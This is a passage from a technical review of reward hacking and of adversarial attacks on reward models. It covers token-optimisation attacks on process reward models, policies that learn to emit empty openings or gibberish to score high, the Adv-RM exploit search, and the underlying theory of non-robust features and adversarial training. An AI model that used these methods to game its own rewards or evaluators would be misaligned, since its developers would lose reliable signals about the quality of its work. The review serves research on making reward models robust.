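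They optimised up to 100 tokens to raise the average score of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. They then added the same tokens to eight flawed solutions from AIME 2025. These are the average scores with 100 tokens:

| Model | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
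| Skywork 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model gave wrong solutions almost the highest possible score, including solutions not used in the search. The tokens were typically connecting words and formatting found in mathematical writing. The larger Skywork model's score rose by only about 0.06, and the Qwen model's score fell.

Each set has only eight solutions, so small differences mean little. Before any attack, the Qwen model's average was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other, a larger gap than any effect in the table except the one on the small Skywork model.

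Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's resistance to its use of the lowest step score, because text that raises one step's score tends to lower another's. The position of the added tokens also matters. The attack put them after the solution for Skywork and before it for Qwen, and left the flawed solution in place both times. If Qwen gives one step 0.2, the solution can't score more than 0.2, however good the added text looks, so the attack can succeed only by changing how the model scores the flawed step.

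The search also ended far below its starting point on the 2024 problems, so the attacker would have done better by adding no text. Perhaps no added text could have helped, or perhaps the search was poor, but the experiment doesn't show which.

### A policy trained on the same scores

For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the AIME 2024 problems, using the process reward model's score as the reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Like PPO, GRPO needs only the reward model's scores.

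A policy trained against the Qwen model reached a reward of 1.0 within the first 100 steps, while its accuracy fell to 0%. For every problem, it wrote the same sentence saying it was about to solve the problem, and then stopped. The lowest step score was excellent because a sentence with no mathematics contains no mathematical errors. The gradient attacker had to work around a flawed solution, so it could not leave the solution out as the policy did.

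The policy trained against the small Skywork model instead learned to write elaborate wrong solutions. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

These runs probably show the problem at its worst. AIME problems are very hard for a policy this small, so it had almost no way to raise its score by solving them. The policies that Wen and colleagues trained on unanswerable questions faced a similar problem. The paper also gives no setting for the KL penalty, and it doesn't report training against the larger Skywork model, so it doesn't show whether that model's partial resistance to added tokens would persist under training.

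Other experiments have ended similarly, however. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes training on a different process reward model, again with the lowest step score as the main signal and with a KL coefficient of 0.001. A 7-billion-parameter policy at first improved from an average of 39.5 to 49.3 on five mathematics benchmarks. Then, at about step 270, accuracy dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. The policy was writing irrelevant pleasantries or nothing at all. The experimenters saw reward hacking in every run that relied on the process reward model alone, though adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems kept their main runs stable.

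They attribute these empty replies to the fact that a process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point. A harmless opening therefore gets the score it would deserve at the start of a good solution, even when no solution follows.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the same thing happened with a judge that reads the complete response. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a policy with a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge was given the question, the response and a correct reference answer, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The policy's responses still shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of stock opening phrases, which the judge consistently marked as correct.

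Zhao and colleagues also reported that the policy's KL divergence surged during this collapse. Many solutions begin with such phrases, but very few end there, so the reference policy would rarely produce one as a complete response. If it produced a particular opening alone one time in a million, a policy that always did so would have a KL divergence of about 14 nats. At the coefficient used in *Stop Summation*, the resulting penalty would be only 0.014 points of reward.

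### How much of the gain was style

The small Skywork model's scores rose while accuracy hardly changed, so Tiwari and colleagues tested what had caused the increase. They rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics, then scored them again. If the content had caused the increase, the rephrased solutions should have scored just as high.

The policy's solutions averaged 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it. Rephrasing brought the average down to 0.472. Style therefore accounts for

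( 0.641 − 0.472 ) / ( 0.641 − 0.246 ) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

of the gain. The remaining 57% survived rephrasing, but that doesn't make it an improvement in reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so the policy may simply have learned to include content that looks right. The split is also approximate, since rewriting a long, confused solution can easily change more than its style.

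The drop of 0.169 is much larger than in the first test, where rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered Skywork's average by only 0.02. The first test used the larger Skywork model and this one the smaller, so size may explain part of the difference. Even so, a score that barely changes with style on ordinary solutions may change a lot on the solutions a policy learns to write, and a developer who tested only ordinary solutions would have found no problem.

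### Setting two reward models against each other

Ordinary training does not favor an exploit over a better answer if both raise the policy's score equally. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to produce exploits by rewarding responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. The second model takes the place of a human who would reject the response, so the search needs no human labels.

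For a prompt x and response y, the attacking policy's reward is

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. The constant C makes the second case always worse than the first, so the policy has to get a score above T(x) from the target. After that, it gains most by lowering the second model's score.

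Rewarding only the difference between the two models' scores would not work as well. Suppose one response scores 4 on the target and 1 on the second model, while another scores 1 and −2. The difference is three points in both cases, but both models rate the first response as better than average. Subtracting λ = 10 times the second model's score gives the first response a reward of 4 − 10 = −6 and the second a reward of 1 + 20 = 21. The policy therefore learns to write responses that at least one model rates as poor. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ from 8 to 12, and found that weighting the two models equally cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold T(x), the attack never succeeded.

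They first tested the method with a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold reward and two smaller models trained on its labels. The smaller models differed only in a random seed. Besides the basic criterion of opposite rankings, they used a strict one. The target had to score the response above average, while the gold reward had to place it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. These are the success rates on test prompts:

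| Attack | Opposite order | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Swap words for synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewrite in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Train an ordinary policy for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

Of these attacks, synonym swapping is the closest to a norm-bounded attack. It failed the strict test even with at least 50 attempts per prompt, compared with four for Adv-RM. Replacing a few words with synonyms rarely makes a good answer bad, so the attack can gain little undeserved score.

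Over-training meant running ordinary reinforcement learning against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. The resulting policies often wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models, and four people judged 50 pairs of responses for each method without knowing which method had produced them. Here they applied only the basic criterion.

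| Target | Synonyms | Over-training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 18% | 79% |

The weaknesses differed from model to model, and attacks on one model transferred poorly to the others. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation.

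DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B also judged the pairs, with erratic results. Human judges confirmed 83% of the Adv-RM attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that language model judges may be fooled by the same responses as the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 also erred in the other direction, counting 56% of the synonym attacks on the Skywork model as successes, compared with 20% for the human judges. An experiment that uses a single language model as its gold reward could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate how often exploits occur.

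The rates for Adv-RM show that reinforcement learning can find severe errors in leading reward models when the attacker is trained to look for them. They don't predict how often ordinary RLHF will find such errors. The over-training column is a better guide to that, and its rates of 18% to 24% are not obviously worse than normal disagreement between human labelers. InstructGPT's contractors, for instance, disagreed with one another on about 27% of comparisons. Adv-RM can also miss errors, because it doesn't reward the attacker for a bad response that both reward models score highly.

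### Searching outside natural language

Adv-RM's attacks all began as ordinary text because the attacking policy started from a normal language model. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction by putting a fixed scrambling step between the policy and the reward model, so the reward model received only a scrambled version of the policy's output.

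In one version of the attack, the policy and the reward model used different vocabularies, and the experimenters passed the policy's token numbers to the reward model unchanged, so the same number stood for a different piece of text. In the other version, the models shared a vocabulary, and a random permutation swapped nearly every token for another. In both versions, a fluent answer from the policy became gibberish before the reward model scored it. GRPO then trained the policy on those scores without a KL penalty. The attack needed no gradients from the reward model and no additional model.

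The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained the policies on 10,000 real user prompts and tested them on another 100, with eight responses to each.

| Responses | Average score | Share that outscored GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Trained policy, different token lists | 33.6 | 97.6% |
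| Trained policy, random permutation | 43.8 | 100% |

In the Bradley-Terry model, the 26.3-point gap between 43.8 and 17.5 gives the GPT-5 answer roughly four chances in a trillion of being preferred to the gibberish. The gap was smaller on a second target, built on a Qwen model, where GPT-5's answers averaged 8.1 and the two attacks averaged 16.9 and 14.8. More than 92% of the attacking responses still outscored GPT-5's.

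With the random permutation, the policy's responses averaged a reward of −18.2 before training, lower than random tokens, and only about 1% of them outscored GPT-5's. So the reward model overrates particular patterns that the policy had to find through training, rather than nonsense in general.

The patterns can be long. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses from the version with different token lists at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the remainder. At every shortened length, the responses scored below the GPT-5 average. They scored about 7 when cut at 1,792 tokens and more than 30 at the full 2,048, so nearly all of the undeserved reward depended on the last eighth of the response.

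The study's policy was both scrambled and trained without a KL penalty, so the results don't show how much each contributed. Training an unscrambled policy without a KL penalty would show whether a policy that starts from English can reach such patterns.

### What each attacker was free to do

| Attacker | Could change | Learned from | Link to ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search on process reward models | Up to 100 tokens beside a flawed solution | Gradients | None |
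| Policy trained on process scores | The whole response | Scores | Started from a normal language model |
| Adv-RM policy | The whole response | Scores from two models | Started from a normal language model |
| Policy with scrambled output | The whole response, through a fixed mapping | Scores | None after scrambling |

The only attacker with gradients failed against the Qwen model, while a policy that saw only scores exploited it easily. The gradient attacker had more information, but it was also the only one that had to keep a flawed solution. A developer who relied on the gradient test would have judged the Qwen model the safest of the three. A failed attack is evidence only about the changes that attacker could make, and a policy in training can make others.

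A successful gradient attack can mislead in the opposite direction. Kwa and colleagues found a high-scoring sequence that no KL-penalised policy would write. Its improbability averages about 10 nats per token over 133 tokens, so a language model would be about as unlikely to produce it as a sequence of tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama 2's (10.4 nats per token).

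The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what keeps an ordinary policy from writing the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose a policy could gain 26.3 points by always writing one particular response of 2,048 tokens. With β = 0.05, the gain exceeds the KL penalty only if the KL divergence is below 26.3 / 0.05 = 526 nats, or about a quarter of a nat per token. The divergence for gibberish is probably much higher, even though repetition makes its later tokens easier to predict, so the penalty should keep the policy away from it. With β = 0.001, the limit rises to nearly 13 nats per token, and the policy could come out ahead by writing noise.

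At such a low β, the main protection is the policy's tendency to write fluent text. To learn to produce the gibberish, the policy would first have to produce half-garbled answers, and the low scores for random tokens and for scrambled text before training suggest that these would usually earn less reward. But this protection is limited, since the Adv-RM policy also started from a normal language model and still learned to put nonsense in the middle of its answers once its reward favoured it.

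There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on a policy's language staying the same. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, any fixed limit on how far a model's reasoning drifts from human language also limits its expected reward, and that a larger limit always permits a higher one. The theorem concerns the best achievable reward and doesn't show that drift will actually happen in training, but it implies that a policy near its limit could still gain reward by drifting further.

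Keeping a policy close to ordinary language does little to prevent fluent exploits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that policies trained against a language-model judge hacked their reward to a similar degree with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge's scores served as the gold reward. A KL penalty strong enough to rule out gibberish may still allow an empty opening sentence or a persuasive wrong answer, because the reference policy already writes similar text.

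## Non-robust features and why an accurate reward model can be exploited

Some of the reward models that gave high scores to repeated prompts and gibberish were among the most accurate available. Research on classifiers suggests that their accuracy and vulnerability may have the same source. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Ordinary training teaches a classifier to use any pattern that helps it predict the label. On this account, an attack alters patterns that do predict the label on ordinary images, so correcting faults in the network would not eliminate adversarial examples.

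### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

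E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the correct label on ordinary inputs, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it predict the wrong one. The usual training loss depends only on how well the model predicts labels on ordinary inputs, so training doesn't favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

For a reward model, the label is the judge's choice between two responses, and a feature is a difference between them. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of comparisons. Let f be +1 if the first response is longer and −1 if the second is, and let y be +1 if the first response wins and −1 if the second does. Then the average of y · f is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so length is a useful feature. If a policy can pad the worse response until it is longer, y · f becomes −1 for every pair. Length is therefore non-robust, even though the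 padding is not confined to an ε-ball around the original response.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To show that non-robust features predict labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost no other features did. They chose a new class for each image and used a gradient attack to alter the image so that a standard classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the new class. The change was too small to notice, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

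The new classes were chosen either at random or by a fixed rule. Random choice makes the visible content useless for predicting the label. A fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat", makes that content misleading, because a classifier that learns to recognise dogs by their shape will call real dogs cats.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
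| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The classifier trained under the fixed rule scored more than 40% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, even though every visible cue in its training set pointed to the wrong class. It must have learned from the small changes, which evidently contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of the new class.

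### Objections to the account

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the attack may also add faint traces of robust features. He estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random-label experiment, which leaves most of the accuracy unexplained.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found adversarial examples that contain no useful feature at all. He attacked one network while requiring ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, to keep giving the correct label. The attack minimises

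L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x, y)

where f is the target network, t the wrong class, y the correct class and f_i the other networks. Any pattern that all the networks had learned would raise the second term, so the search favours errors peculiar to the target.

The attack still fooled the target 98.6% of the time under an ℓ∞ limit, compared with 99.6% for PGD. But only 0.8% of its examples fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these examples, the new classifier's accuracy on ordinary images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with PGD examples.

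He also built an example in which vulnerability comes purely from overfitting. The task was to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained to fit 99.9% of the noisy labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

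This matters for reward models because human preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. If they each made independent mistakes at the same rate, that rate would be about 16%, which is higher than in Nakkiran's example.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, fixing the bugs won't remove those. The two positions are compatible, and the kind of error an attack finds depends on its search method.

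In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful. They trained networks on images containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labels and three methods that learn without labels, such as predicting hidden parts of an image. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79% of the accuracy obtained from natural images under every method, while non-robust features preserved as little as 31%. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

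Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model trained to predict text and fitting it to preferences. If the result for images carries over to reward models, some exploits may depend on the preference loss and might not work against a judge trained differently.

### Interference between features

More recent work looks for the cause in how networks store features. A layer has a limited number of dimensions, and it can represent more features than that only if their directions overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe what happens when the network reads one feature from such a layer:

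reading of feature j = a_j + Σ a_i · (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i

Here a_i is how strongly feature i is present, v_i is its direction, and v_i · v_j measures how much two directions overlap. The sum is interference, which usually stays small because few features are present in any one input, but an attacker can activate many at once so that their overlaps add up.

Suppose 200 features unrelated to quality each overlap by 0.05 with the direction that a reward model uses to measure quality. Activating each feature by 0.1 raises the score by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1 point, although the response is no better.

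Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to pass information about many classes through fewer dimensions. The changes found by PGD matched those predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match). When the network had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. In larger image networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the overlaps and the attack's effects on other classes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with ten dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

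Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models, they found that more superposition generally made networks easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. Their evidence from a real image network is less direct, because they could measure superposition there only by a proxy and could not change it. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Stevinson and colleagues' evidence is also limited, because for deep networks it consists of correlations with overlaps in the final layer, and they did not recover the features in earlier layers.

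That limit matters for reward models because an image classifier's final layer has a direction for every class, while a reward model's final layer produces one number, so any harmful crowding would have to occur earlier in the network. Interference is therefore still a conjecture for reward models, though it fits the gibberish exploits better than the data-based account does. Human judges are unlikely to have preferred gibberish often enough for a reward model to learn it as a sign of quality, but an unfamiliar combination of tokens could easily activate many overlapping features.

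### Accuracy on ordinary pairs does not reveal the weakness

Held-out accuracy measures how well a reward model's features agree with human choices on ordinary responses. It doesn't measure what happens when someone changes those features on purpose. Two reward models could have the same accuracy even if one relies on the quality of the reasoning and the other on the style of answers that people tend to prefer.

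The original RewardBench test accidentally contained an example of this. In its mathematics problems, the correct solution always put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always put it under an "Answer" heading. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and ranking accuracy could fall from more than 95% to 73%. In at least 22% of the pairs, the ranking must have depended on the format, and the original test had counted those rankings as correct.

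The swap was one of 28 changes in reWordBench. Others add quotation marks, put spaces around punctuation, introduce typing errors, paraphrase the text or append "# bad" to each line of correct code. Wu and colleagues normally changed both responses in a pair, so a change that made the style worse shouldn't affect which response was better. They tested ten leading reward models, seven that output a score and three that compare responses by generating text. Both types lost substantial accuracy, in some cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring model with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

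Not all of these losses are evidence of non-robust features, since a typing error may just make a response harder to read. The format swap is a cleaner test because it reverses a cue that had predicted the label, much as an adversarial attack does. Wu and colleagues designed all the changes by hand and didn't search for each model's weak points, so they expect targeted attacks to do more damage.

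In the synthetic experiment for Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between the two smaller reward models correlated with response quality, as scored by the gold reward. The correlation was only −0.05 on ordinary responses but −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. A developer who studied only ordinary responses would have concluded that disagreement was almost unrelated to quality.

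Length is probably the most familiar feature of this kind. Wu and colleagues, citing Singhal and colleagues, note that preference data may favour longer responses and that reward models can overfit to this pattern. Because longer responses often win, a reward model that relies on length would tend to score well on test pairs drawn from the same data.

### What it costs to remove a non-robust feature

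If non-robust features contribute to accuracy, removing them should reduce it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a toy problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features is y · η plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.

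With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The average is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the label with more than 99% accuracy. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 moves the average from 0.03 · y to −0.03 · y, and the accuracy falls below 1%. The same shift can't reverse the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

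No classifier can avoid this tradeoff. On ordinary data, the strong and weak features conflict about 5% of the time, and the weak ones are nearly always correct. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of the data, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of those conflicts. After the attack, the features conflict 95% of the time and the strong feature is correct. The classifier still follows it in at most a fifth of conflicts, so its accuracy is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. In general, a standard accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to 19δ in this problem. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

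Tsipras and colleagues describe a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness that comes from the data distribution, so more data would not remove it. Other problems don't have this tradeoff. Ilyas and colleagues give an example where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still learns non-robust features.

Wu and colleagues provide a test for reward models. They trained one to give similar scores to a response y and a machine-written paraphrase y′, using the loss

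( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

where s is the human rating and α = 10. The table compares its ranking accuracy with that of a standard reward model trained on the same ratings.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | Paraphrase-trained, original pairs | Paraphrase-trained, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
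| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points. It raised accuracy on the changed pairs by 3.2 to 4.3 points, except in the safety category, where accuracy fell by 2.2 points. It also helped with changes other than paraphrases, reducing the accuracy loss they caused in the chat category from 15.9 to 8.3 points. Adding the paraphrases as extra training data without the penalty on score differences helped less.

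Accuracy on the original pairs falls, as the toy problem predicts, but part of the drop may not be a real loss. Some of the original accuracy came from cues like the answer box, and a reward model that stops using such cues should score lower on a test that contains them.

Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses. A language model judge preferred the paraphrase-trained model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. This is encouraging, but picking from 64 responses allows at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence, far less optimization pressure than a long reinforcement learning run can apply. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used in training, so a human evaluation would be more convincing.

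Making a model more robust doesn't always reduce its ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on handwritten digits when training examples were scarce, as human preference data often is. Bukharin and colleagues saw no drop in RewardBench performance after adversarial training. Their training examples included long answers with nonsense in the middle, and a reward model can learn to score such answers lower without losing anything that helps it rank normal ones.

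### Do exploits transfer between reward models?

If exploits come from features of the data, reward models trained on similar data should be open to the same exploits. Ilyas and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained five types of network on the apparently mislabelled images made by attacking a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

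However, training on similar data may not be enough for attacks to transfer between models. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on the same kind of data from different random starting points. When the inputs were correlated across all classes, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when they were correlated only between pairs of classes and 5% when they were independent. Strong correlations made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, whereas independent inputs allowed many arrangements.

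The main evidence for reward models comes from Bukharin and colleagues, who tried each Adv-RM attack on the other target models. They report some weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models, even though NVIDIA developed both. At face value, these results contradict the prediction.

Differences in training data might explain it. Developers collect different prompts and judgments, and a quirk in one dataset may be missing from another. Only a controlled comparison could show how much this contributed.

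There is better evidence for another possible cause, model-specific bugs. The two reward models in Adv-RM's synthetic experiment differed only in their random seed, yet the attack found severe errors in the target model for every test prompt. Evidently, reward models trained on the same data can still have many errors that they don't share.

The design of the attack may explain even more, because Adv-RM also rewards a low score from a second reward model. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the Skywork model and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, that second model was the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron. They therefore trained those two attacks not to fool the 70-billion-parameter model, so the lack of transfer to it is unsurprising. When they attacked the 70-billion-parameter model, the second model was an in-house reward model. That would have discouraged transfer to the larger Nemotron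 only if the in-house model and the larger Nemotron make similar errors.

Nakkiran used nearly the same method when he required ten other networks to stay correct, and it cut transfer from 52.1% to 0.8%. The PGD result shows that the image classifiers in his experiment shared many errors, but his search avoided them. Adv-RM's weak transfer is therefore compatible with reward models that share many exploits.

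A fair test would be to attack one reward model using only its score, then check whether the resulting exploits also work on other reward models trained on the same or different data. Finding enough exploits would be difficult, because ordinary over-training rarely produced any that met the strict criterion in the synthetic experiment.

The reWordBench results suggest that reward models share some weaknesses, since the same hand-made changes hurt models of different types and sizes. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody tuned the changes to one model before trying them on another. Shared weaknesses matter to developers who combine several reward models, because averaging the scores can't remove an error that all the models make.

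### Detail is different from a stray token

The classifier account groups features that people value in moderation, such as detail, with features that have no value, such as a stray token that happens to raise the score. It counts both as non-robust because a policy can increase either without improving the answer.

The difference shows up when a developer tries to repair the reward model. Suppose the true value of an answer of n hundred words is 4n − n², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. A reward model trained on answers of 50 to 150 words might learn the straight line 2n + 1.

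| Length | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 1.75 | 2 |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 150 words | 3.75 | 4 |
| 200 words | 4 | 5 |
| 400 words | 0 | 9 |
| 600 words | −12 | 13 |

Within the training range, this reward model always ranks the longer of two answers higher, and it is correct 100% of the time. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers will at first improve them and then make them steadily worse, while the score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues' gold reward similarly rose and then fell.

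The reward model lacks judgments of answers longer than 200 words, from which it could learn that extra length eventually stops helping. Training it to ignore length would prevent the exploit, but would be the wrong repair because the model could no longer give a 150-word answer the two extra points it deserves over a 50-word one.

A reward model should ignore a stray token. A developer can add the token to one of two copies of a response and train the model to give both the same score. Accuracy should then fall only on test pairs where the token indicated which response was preferred. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty works the same way, and it suits wording because wording usually has little effect on an answer's value.

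Many features lie between these extremes. Headings, for example, help in a long reference answer but get in the way in a short reply, and over-trained policies in the Adv-RM experiments tended to use too much formatting. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people decide which changes shouldn't matter. This was easy to decide for their images, since nobody could see the changes. For a reward model, whether a change should matter depends on the prompt and on how much of the feature the response already has, so developers need people to judge responses that overuse a feature as well as ordinary ones.

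## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and protection against unseen attacks

A developer who has found exploits in a reward model can label them as bad responses, add them to the preference data and retrain the model. In image classifiers, this kind of adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting and protects poorly against unfamiliar attacks. Either weakness could leave a reward model resistant to the exploits its developer collected but vulnerable to the ones the next policy finds.

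### Robustness peaks early and then declines

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and tracked how often PGD fooled the network on test images. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 passes through the training data and again after 150.

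Shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, the error on attacked test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It surprised them because large networks trained in the ordinary way usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get worse, however long they train.

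The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Lowest error on attacked test images | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Lowering the learning rate gradually did not prevent the decline, and it made the best result worse.

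This finding casts doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES, which penalises a network for changing its output under attack, had reported an error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and many saw this as a substantial improvement on PGD training. But that figure came from an early checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. With the same network design and test attack, their best checkpoint from plain PGD training had an error of 42.3%. They conclude that stopping PGD training early can match the gains of virtually all the newer algorithms.

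Picking the best checkpoint by its error on the test set can make that error unfairly low, so they also tried choosing when to stop without the test set, using a smaller network. They held out 1,000 training images, attacked them after each pass through the training data, and used the error on them to decide when to stop. The resulting network had an error of 46.9% on attacked test images, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, masking parts of images and blending pairs of images, did worse when used without early stopping, with final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%.

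Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal the decline. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the best and final checkpoints of a similar CIFAR-10 network. Between the two, accuracy on attacked test images fell from 52.6% to 44.9%, while accuracy on unaltered ones rose from 83.8% to 84.8%. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the higher accuracy on unaltered images would have picked the less robust network.

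### What the network may be memorising

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the usual training labels, which push the network to be completely certain of one class. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attacked version of such an image may not clearly belong to either. The network can become certain about it only by memorising it, which harms its predictions for other images.

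They give two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting disappeared when the attacker could make only very small changes, which leave fewer images ambiguous. Largely the same training images were hard for two networks trained from different random starting points, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to lie in the images.

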